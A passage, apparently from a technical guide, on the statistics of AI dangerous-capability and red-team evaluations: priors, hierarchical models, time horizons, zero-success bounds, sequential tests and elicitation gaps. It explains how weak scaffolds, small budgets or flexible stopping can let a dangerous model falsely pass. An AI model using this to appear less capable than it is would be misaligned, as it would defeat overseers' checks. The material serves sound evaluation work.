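| Any mean is equally likely | 19% |
| Mean of about 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points | 2% |
| Mean of about 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points | 9% |
| Mean of about 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points | 37% |
| Any mean, but family rates have a standard deviation of 10 points | 8% |
| Any mean, but family rates have a standard deviation of 30 points | 24% |

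Priors based on older models tend to be too low when models are improving, which makes false passes more likely. For example, a developer might expect its new model to score 30% because the previous one scored about that much. If its models have been gaining around ten points per assessment, 40% would be a fairer expectation.

The last two rows concern the spread between families, which eight rates can't determine precisely. A developer that assumes the families are similar will get a more confident answer, because it is also assuming that new families will resemble the old ones.

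More families would settle most of these disagreements. If the developer had 80 families with the same mean and spread, the chance would be below 1% for all four assumptions about the mean. With eight families, the developer should choose a prior before testing, also publish the result for a flat prior, and treat the case as unclear if reasonable priors lead to different verdicts.

The probability also depends on whether it refers to new families or those in the suite. For the eight families tested, the chance that the mean exceeds 50% is only about 4%. A hierarchical model can produce either figure, so using one doesn't guarantee that the reported error covers untested families.

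Readers can easily mistake an interval for the average over tested tasks for one that also covers untested kinds of task. Llewellyn and colleagues use a model that groups similar prompts, gives each group its own success rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand, and then averages the groups. On one set of attacks against a small language model, treating the prompts as independent gave a success rate of 31%, with an interval from 22% to 40%. Their model gave 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%. Their interval is narrower, even though the model counted fewer independent prompts, because it describes the average over the groups it found. It doesn't allow for the kinds of attack that the test left out.

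### What mixed models added in NIST's tests

NIST used a close relative of this approach, the generalized linear mixed model, to analyze its results for 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). In the mixed model, each question has its own difficulty, drawn from a distribution estimated from the data.

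The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from plain averages, but with narrower intervals. Keller and colleagues also tested the approach on simulated data and found that it gave correct estimates and used the data more efficiently.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of task difficulties. NIST limits its claim to models that are "well specified", meaning that these assumptions roughly match the data, and notes that mixed models provide some ways to check them. A narrower interval makes it easier for an AI model to pass. If the AI model passes only with the narrower interval, the developer should be able to defend the assumptions behind it.

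Mixed models can also show whether an AI model fails on particular questions or is inconsistent from run to run. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent between runs, but their success varied more between questions. The same pattern in a hacking suite would matter a great deal to an attacker, because retrying helps with tasks on which the AI model is inconsistent but not with those it always fails.

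Developers can use a general Bayesian framework released in 2025 instead of writing these models from scratch. It works for nested evaluations of AI agents, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and lets developers compare alternative models formally.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Pooling is especially tempting when people rather than AI models attempt the tasks, since each attempt is expensive and successes may be rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work related to making viruses. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 people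 had only the internet.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that used harmless materials. The main result was the share who completed the three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The table shows each task's success rate in the AI group divided by the rate in the internet group. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

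| Task | Ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.29 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. Cell culture comes close, with success rates of 68.8% and 55.3%. Tasks with few successes provide little information on their own. For example, the data for RNA quantification are consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

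After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a hierarchical model. They estimated that AI help would multiply the success rate on a new task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. If a policy set the danger threshold at a tripling of novices' success on such tasks, this result would rule out the tested AI models reaching it. If the threshold were a doubling, the result would be inconclusive.

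They compared four versions of the analysis. Two used only the totals for each task, and two also allowed for differences in participants' skill. In each pair, one version estimated the effect of AI separately for every task (independent), and the other partially pooled the effects across tasks (hierarchical).

| Version | Predictive score | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Participant skill, hierarchical | −309.0 | 94.4 |
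| Participant skill, independent | −310.8 | 97.9 |
| Task totals, hierarchical | −362.7 | 7.2 |
| Task totals, independent | −364.9 | 10.0 |

The predictive score measures how well a version of the model predicts results left out of the fit, and scores closer to zero are better. Allowing for differences in participants' skill improved the score by about 54 points, while pooling across tasks improved it by about 2. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that people differed in skill, but hardly any evidence that pooling improves predictions.

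The last column shows the effect of partial pooling. With task totals, the independent version estimates a base rate and an AI effect for each of the five tasks, or ten quantities in all. The hierarchical version behaves as though it had about seven, because each task's estimates also use data from the other tasks.

All four versions gave broadly similar overall effects but differed on individual tasks. The choice of version therefore matters little for the general claim that AI gives a modest benefit, but matters more for claims about a particular step.

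Pooling can reverse the direction of an estimate, as it did for the three core tasks. The AI group completed them slightly less often, with a ratio of 0.79, but the hierarchical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so using the other results too is reasonable. But the AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, which is a reason to expect less benefit there. A hierarchical model that treats the tasks as exchangeable doesn't use this information.

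The trial was also less informative than Hong and colleagues had planned, because they had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core tasks and observed much lower ones. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They learned more by recording how far participants advanced through each task. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and for each task analyzed this way, the probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%. Evaluators who expect few complete successes can divide tasks into steps before testing.

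Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the AI models dated from mid-2025. The interval accounts for chance variation in the trial, but not for better models or more skilled users.

### Estimating how hard each task is

When only one AI model attempts a suite, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the tasks are hard. Results from several AI models on the same tasks can separate the two. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, estimates an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each question:

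P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−a(θ − b)) )

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task distinguishes strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If difficulty exceeds ability by one unit, the chance is 27% when a = 1 and 12% when a = 2.

A developer could use this to replace tasks that have leaked or become too easy. As long as some tasks stay the same, scores on the old and new suites are on the same scale, and the developer can set the cut-off as an ability level instead of a percentage. Adding hard tasks would then not automatically lower a model's result. But estimating the difficulties requires data from many AI models, and one developer may have tested only a few on its own suite.

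The method also assumes that a single ability explains why results on different tasks are correlated. Once a model's ability is known, its success on one task should not help predict its success on another. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of assumption with results from more than 4,000 language models on a public leaderboard. They compared six structures and found that one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark described the data best. Even then, results on some questions were more correlated than that structure could explain.

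In a dangerous-capability suite, a similar structure would have one general hacking ability plus a separate ability for each task family. Leaving out the family abilities would make the developer overconfident, for the same reason that treating 40 related tasks as unrelated does. Counting AI models can also overstate the amount of evidence. Many of the leaderboard's 4,000 entries were modified versions of a few base models, so they provided far fewer than 4,000 independent examples.

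### METR's time horizon

METR can estimate a model's time horizon without results from many other AI models, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human experts' time, at which an AI model is expected to succeed half the time.

To find it, METR runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to 20. The curve can be written as

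P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t / h)^β )

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, the model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. With β = 0.5, it would reach 80% only on tasks of 45 minutes. A developer worried about reliable attacks would therefore need the 80% horizon as well.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses a three-level bootstrap to compute its intervals. It resamples task families, then tasks within the chosen families, then runs of the chosen tasks, and refits the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Like a hierarchical model, this accounts for the similarity between runs of the same task and between tasks in the same family, but it doesn't pool results across families.

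A horizon is an average over tasks of a given length, and a model's results on individual tasks can differ greatly from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model whose horizon is well below a cut-off may still reliably complete some tasks longer than the cut-off.

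The logistic curve also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested this with item response theory and a flexible curve, using results from 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flexible curve also better predicted results left out of the fit.

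Human times are uncertain too, yet the standard analysis treats them as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals became 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

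The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in all of these analyses. That is reassuring for forecasts, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend. It is less reassuring for a pass/fail decision, which compares one model with a fixed level. If a developer set its cut-off at 20 hours, a factor of 2.3 could move a model's horizon from 12 hours to about 28.

Changing the suite had a smaller effect. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new horizons generally fell within the old intervals. This is a limited check because both sets contained the same broad kinds of tasks.

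### When a model outgrows the suite

To estimate an AI model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, evaluators need tasks that it often fails. If it succeeds on nearly every task, a curve that puts the horizon just beyond the longest tasks fits the results almost as well as one that puts it far higher. If the model succeeds on every run, a horizon of infinity fits best, and any finite estimate comes from a prior or another restriction on the curve.

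*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this happening to METR's suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little less than half the estimate, while the upper end is more than five times the estimate. Cotra attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated suite, and adds that the human times for its few long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

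A developer with a cut-off of 40 hours couldn't pass this model, even though the estimate of 12 hours is far below the cut-off. The result does make a horizon below 5 hours unlikely, subject to errors in the human times, so a developer with a cut-off of 4 hours could conclude that the model had crossed it.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The solution was to build harder tasks. METR released an updated assessment in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly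 every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would outgrow a suite in about seven months if its hardest tasks were four times as long as their current horizon.

Longer tasks are also harder to score. The new assessment includes open-ended work, such as designing evaluations for AI models, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models' time horizons on tasks that a program can check are therefore weak evidence of their ability to do this kind of work. A developer whose capability threshold covers both kinds of task should estimate them separately, since a single average would understate the model's ability on the checkable ones.

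## Work out what few or no successes can rule out

A suite can also be too hard for a model, which leaves the developer with few or no successes. Whether the model ever succeeds depends on the number of runs as well as its ability. A model with a 1% success rate will fail ten runs in a row about 90% of the time. The developer therefore needs to work out the highest success rate that the results don't rule out.

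### No successes at all

If a model succeeds on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, it fails all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible rate, the developer sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 failures, p is 9.5%. A model with a higher success rate would fail all 30 attempts less than 5% of the time, so the developer can rule out rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Solving for n gives the number of failures needed to rule out a chosen rate. For 1%, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the developer needs 299 independent failures.

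The rule of three approximates the upper bound as 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial suffers a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. The 3 applies to 95% confidence and becomes about 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers the exact formula because it works at any confidence level. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI control policies in simulation, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence, and would need 59 at 95%.

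The invented model failed all ten attempts at seven of its 40 tasks. Its true success rate on any one of those tasks could still be as high as 26%. A model with that rate would have a 95% chance of solving the task at least once in its next ten attempts.

The success rate a developer should try to rule out depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence, that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of ever succeeding at a task. The developer needs about 58 runs with no successes for each attempt the attacker can make, or about 5,800 for an attacker with 100 attempts.

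For an attack with several steps, the number of test failures a developer needs to see depends on whether a failed attempt sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose there are four steps, and the attacker can make 1,000 attempts in total, each at a single step. The developer wants the risk of a completed attack to be at most 1%, at 95% confidence. A formula from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues gives 13 test failures at each step if every failed attempt sends the attacker back to the start, and about 1,070 if the attacker keeps completed steps. Both figures assume that the model does no better in a real attack than it did when tested on each step.

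### Runs, tasks or families

These formulas require independent trials. Suppose an older model from the same developer had failed all 400 runs of the invented suite. The 95% upper confidence bound would depend on what the developer counts as a trial.

| Trial | Number | Upper bound | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 400 | 0.7% | The average success rate on these 40 tasks |
| Task | 40 | 7.2% | The share of similar tasks that the model would solve within ten runs |
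| Family | 8 | 31% | The share of similar families in which the model would succeed at least once in 50 runs |

The first bound holds even if some of the 40 tasks are easier than others, but it covers only those tasks. It can't cover new ones because a model might always solve 10% of all tasks of this kind and never solve the rest. If a developer picked five tasks at random and ran such a model ten times on each, all 50 runs would fail 59% of the time. If the runs were independent, each with a 10% chance of success, all 50 would fail 0.5% of the time.

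Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives a rough correction. Because the exact formula works only for whole numbers of independent trials, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary between groups.

Kaur also gives a published example of confusion about the unit. In 2023, Anthropic reported that on four of 328 test prompts, Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, for 1,640 responses. The rate per prompt is therefore between 0.3% and 3.1%. Anthropic didn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

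### A few successes

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to records with some successes. For k successes in n runs, the upper bound is the rate p at which a model would have only a 5% chance of k or fewer successes:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

When k = 0, this formula reduces to the one for no successes. In family H, the invented model succeeded in 4 of 50 runs, which gives an upper bound of 17.4%. The two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, runs from 2.2% to 19.2%. Like the 0.7% in the table, these figures apply only to the tasks the developer ran.

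A developer that requires zero successes will often fail to pass a harmless model. The test's power is its chance of avoiding this error, measured here for a model whose true success rate is a stated distance below the limit. The table shows four ways to rule out a success rate of 1% at 95% confidence.

| Successes allowed | Runs needed | Power if the true rate is 0.1% | Power if the true rate is 0.5% |
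|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

All four rows have at most a 5% chance of a false pass. The extra runs reduce false alarms, especially when the model is far below the limit. A model at half the limit would pass less than half the time, even with 773 runs.

With too few runs, the test has zero power, meaning that no model can pass, however harmless it is. If the limit is a 10% success rate and the developer makes only ten runs, even zero successes can't rule out a rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A developer that passes the model anyway is claiming to have ruled out rates above 10% when it has only ruled out rates above 26%.

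When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their one-sided test to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were underpowered at the limits implied by their policy claims. Readers can check other results in a similar way. For example, Phuong and colleagues recorded ten failures per step for early Gemini models, which leaves open a success rate of up to 26% at each step.

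### How far a clean sheet should move belief

An upper bound shows which rates remain possible. A developer may also want to know how much less likely danger has become, and Kaur measures this for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. The measure is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is for a dangerous model and for an acceptable one. For a clean sheet, meaning no harmful outputs in n independent prompts, it is

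LR = ( (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) )ⁿ

where p_u is the unsafe rate of harmful outputs and p_s the acceptable rate. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by LR gives the odds afterwards. Kaur usually sets p_s to half of p_u, because developers often claim to have halved a risk.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 1%, a result of no successes on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, so a developer that had thought danger and safety equally likely would now put the chance of danger at about 7%. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to about 44%. A model at that rate would produce no successes 59% of the time.

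Kaur calculates how many prompts a test with no unsafe responses must include to meet different standards of evidence. A "false certification" occurs when a model that responds unsafely at the unsafe rate gives no unsafe responses in the test.

| What the clean sheet achieves | Unsafe rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
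| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many prompts, so any limit on the number of prompts creates a boundary. If N is the largest feasible number, τ the likelihood ratio the developer requires, and r the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one, the boundary is

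p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / ( N(1 − r) )

With N = 100,000 and r = 0.5, a result with no successes can halve the odds of danger only if the unsafe rate is above about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur derives τ from the loss ratio and the odds before the test.

The boundary depends on what counts as feasible and on the comparison with a halved rate. If the acceptable model never produced the harmful output, a test with no harmful outputs would need only half as many prompts to shift the odds by the same amount. Comparing two models takes more prompts than ruling out a rate for one. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model. AdvBench's 520 prompts give only a 23% chance of detecting that drop, although they are more than enough to rule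 out a 1% rate for a single model.

Evaluators can get past the boundary by changing what they count. A stricter scorer that also flags borderline outputs will produce a higher rate, which takes fewer prompts to rule out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) replaces counts with the probability that each test query will produce the behavior, and extrapolates from these probabilities to the much larger number of queries in deployment. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling those in deployment. The method would also be difficult to use for a long hacking task, because the chance of completing dozens of steps is much harder to measure than the chance of giving one harmful answer.

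### One harmful output or none

Kaur finds that whether a single harmful output outweighs any number of harmless ones depends on the rate in question. The table compares each unsafe rate with half that rate, using 520 prompts.

| Unsafe rate | Effect of a clean sheet on the odds of danger | Effect of exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Divides them by 14 | Divides them by 7 |
| 0.5% | Divides them by 3.7 | Divides them by 1.8 |
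| 0.1% | Divides them by 1.3 | Multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Divides them by 1.03 | Multiplies them by 1.9 |

Finding no harmful outputs and finding a single one are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 0.13%. Above that rate, finding none is stronger evidence, and below it, finding one is. The break-even rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

Kaur's summary is that a run with no harmful outputs can outweigh an observed failure, but a single failure doesn't always point toward danger. If the unsafe rate is 1%, an unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and an acceptable model two or three. A single harmful output is fewer than either would usually produce, so it too is reassuring. A run with none is stronger evidence of safety than a single harmful output is of danger only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and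 0.27%.

All of this concerns how often a model does something. If the question is whether the model can do it at all, one success that evaluators can reproduce is nearly decisive, but finding no successes is almost no evidence that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound, since developers can't be sure how much more the model can do.

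### From harmful outputs to capabilities

The same formulas work for capability tests if successes take the place of harmful outputs, but two things change.

A refusal is a good result in Kaur's setting because it prevents harm. But in a capability test, a developer that counted refusals as failed runs could record no successes even with a highly capable model.

Capability tests also tend to deal with higher rates. Kaur's boundary matters most for harms that might occur once in 100,000 ordinary conversations. A capability test gives the model the dangerous task directly, where a success rate of 10% might already be alarming, and 29 independent failures are enough to rule out a rate that high. Capability tests are therefore often on the favorable side of the boundary, unless attackers can make thousands of private attempts.

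### A hundred probes can be one trial

Skilled testers usually study the model's reply to each prompt before choosing the next. Kaur warns that an expert who sends 100 prompts this way has run one trial, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. If the expert starts with a wrong idea about how to get the model to succeed, all 100 may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed, without using any information from the first.

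A hundred independent failures would rule out success rates above 3%. A single failed campaign rules out only a chance above 95% that a whole campaign succeeds, and five failed campaigns rule out a chance above 45%. The same applies to an AI agent that tries 100 exploits in one session, since it may repeat one misunderstanding throughout.

A good red-team campaign can be far more informative than a single prompt. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, as much as finding no unsafe results on about 4,400 prompts when the unsafe rate is 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Kaur concludes that a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a red-team procedure informative.

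### Positive controls

To interpret a failed campaign, evaluators need to know how often the same procedure succeeds when the capability is present. They can measure this by running the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the procedure never succeeds with that model either, its failure with the new model is no evidence that the new model lacks the capability.

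*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, shows that agents can look safer because they are less able to act. When the researchers removed screenshots from 200 test cases, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of cases in which the agents failed to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. A broken tool could produce the same misleading result in a hacking suite.

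In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) also planted a weakness. They simulated an AI system that answered science questions, made its chemistry answers worse, and tested whether different auditing strategies would find the problem. Strategies that chose their questions in advance often missed it and passed the system, while an auditor that knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 questions to find it. A result of "no problem found" was therefore much stronger evidence from some strategies than from others.

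The control's success rate is an estimate. If a procedure succeeds against the control in nine campaigns out of ten, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for its true rate is 61%. At a true rate of 90%, three campaigns in a row against an equally capable model would all fail only 0.1% of the time. At 61%, they would all fail 6% of the time, which is too often to rule out the capability at 95% confidence.

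Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. A control may be hard to find when no existing model has reached the threshold. The developer could then train a model for the tasks, or have human experts attempt them through the same interface. Human success would at least show that the tasks are solvable and the tools work, but not that the prompts bring out a model's full ability.

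### Why stopping when the result looks good breaks an ordinary test

Suppose a developer plans 299 runs to rule out a rate of 1%, but the model succeeds once. Going by the table of allowed successes, the developer could continue to 473 runs, where one success is acceptable. They could then extend to 628 runs after a second success and to 773 after a third.

Each of these tests has at most a 5% chance of a false pass if the developer chooses it in advance. But a developer that moves from one to the next gives the model four chances to pass. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a false pass at one of the four stages is about 11%, and further extensions would raise it. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who checks an ordinary p-value continuously, with no limit on the number of trials, is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis, which here is that the model is dangerous.

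Stopping at the first success and refusing a pass can't produce a false pass. *CORE-RL* suggests adding trials only while early results leave a pass feasible. This saves effort, but to keep the error rate at 5%, the developer needs a rule that accounts for checking the results repeatedly.

Group sequential testing, which medical researchers developed for clinical trials, is one such rule. The developer fixes the number of looks in advance and makes each look stricter than a single test would be. For example, with five looks and an overall limit of 5%, one common method sets the p-value cutoff a little below 2% at each look. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to AI evaluation in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. One of their stopping rules ends the test once there is enough confidence that the score is above or below a preset level, which suits a pass/fail decision.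 Their version relies on a normal approximation, so it is a poor fit for tests with almost no successes.

### The sequential probability ratio test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the developer check the results after every run.

1. Choose a dangerous success rate and an acceptable one, such as 10% and 2%.
2. Choose the error rates, such as a 5% chance of a false pass at the dangerous rate and a 10% chance of a false alarm at the acceptable rate.
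3. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1. After a success, multiply it by 0.10/0.02 = 5. After a failure, multiply it by 0.90/0.98 = 0.918.
4. Pass the model if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.90 = 0.056 or lower.
5. Refuse a pass if the ratio rises to 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 or higher.
6. Otherwise, make another run.

Evaluators can turn the ratio into a count, as *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) shows for a related test. In this example, the model passes once it has at least 34 failures plus 19 for each success, so it needs 34 failures if it has no successes and 53 if it has one. The test ends without a pass if the model has two successes and 11 or fewer failures.

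The best test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits would take 76 runs and allow three successes. The sequential test takes about 50 runs on average if the true rate is 2%, about 30 if it is 10%, and exactly 34 if the model never succeeds. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent, though the saving depends on the chosen rates and error limits.

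Wald's limits give the chosen error rates only approximately. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter rule whose error limit holds no matter how often someone checks the results. To keep false passes at or below 5%, the developer passes the model only when the ratio falls to 1/20 or below. In the example, this requires 36 failures in a row instead of 34.

Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, explain that among tests with the same error rates, Wald's test needs the fewest trials on average when the true success rate is one of the two it is set up to compare. If a model's success rate falls between those two, the test can run longer than a fixed-length test would. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI evaluations, likewise finds that the savings depend on how difficult the decision is. Ho and Thomas set a maximum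 length for their tests of software changes, and they treat a change that is still undecided at that point as having no effect. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities should also set a maximum, but should not pass a model if the test reaches it without a verdict.

If a developer began with the hardest tasks, almost any model could fail 34 times in a row, and so pass the evaluation, before reaching the tasks it could solve. The developer should therefore choose tasks in random order and use a new task for each trial. Stopping early would save little in the invented suite, where runs are cheap, but it would save much more when each trial is a two-week campaign by an expert.

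## Allow for errors that more runs do not remove

The upper bounds so far allow only for chance, both in how each run turned out and in which tasks the developer happened to write. Suppose instead that every run gave the model a faulty tool. All 400 results would be too low, and another 4,000 runs would be too low by the same amount. Statisticians call this kind of error bias. A test score is the sum of three parts:

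measured score = true score + bias + random error

The true score here is the success rate a skilled attacker could get from the model on tasks like those in the threat. More data reduces the random error but not the bias.

Suppose the invented suite has an elicitation gap of 8 points, so skilled effort would have drawn 8 points more out of the model than the test did. The bias is then −8 points, and the best estimate of the true score is 42% + 8 = 50%, exactly at the cut-off. No number of runs changes that. The typical size of the total error combines the bias with the standard error:

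√( bias² + SE² ) = √( 0.08² + 0.086² ) = 0.117

With 4,000 runs instead of 400, it would be 0.116.

Adding families shrinks the random error but can make a false pass more likely. Suppose the true score is exactly 50%, the test reads 8 points low, and the developer passes any model whose upper bound is below 50%. With eight families, the model falsely passes about 21% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 80 families, it falsely passes about 90% of the time, because the interval is narrower but still centered about 8 points too low.

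### Weak prompts and tools

Evaluators can improve a finished model's performance by writing better prompts, giving it tools such as a command line, or adding a scaffold, which is software that organizes the model's work into steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives an early example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

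Newer models' scores still depend on the scaffold. Starace (2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*) ran five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. On the harder of two levels, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold.

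The 28-point difference excludes runs that a software bug interrupted. Counting those runs as failures halves the difference to 14 points, because the bug mostly affected the two better scaffolds. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference. This matters little to a developer, since an attacker can change both the structure and the tools. The gap also varied greatly between models, which matters more because a developer can't safely apply the gap it measured on one model to the next.

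### Token budgets that are too small

Evaluators also limit how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each run may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
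| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two smallest gains have different explanations. The usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro was already large, and the researchers slightly less than doubled it. On HealthBench, they multiplied the budget by about 600 and the models still barely improved, so a shortage of tokens was not limiting them. The averages for the first two benchmarks combine gains that varied by about 10 points between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

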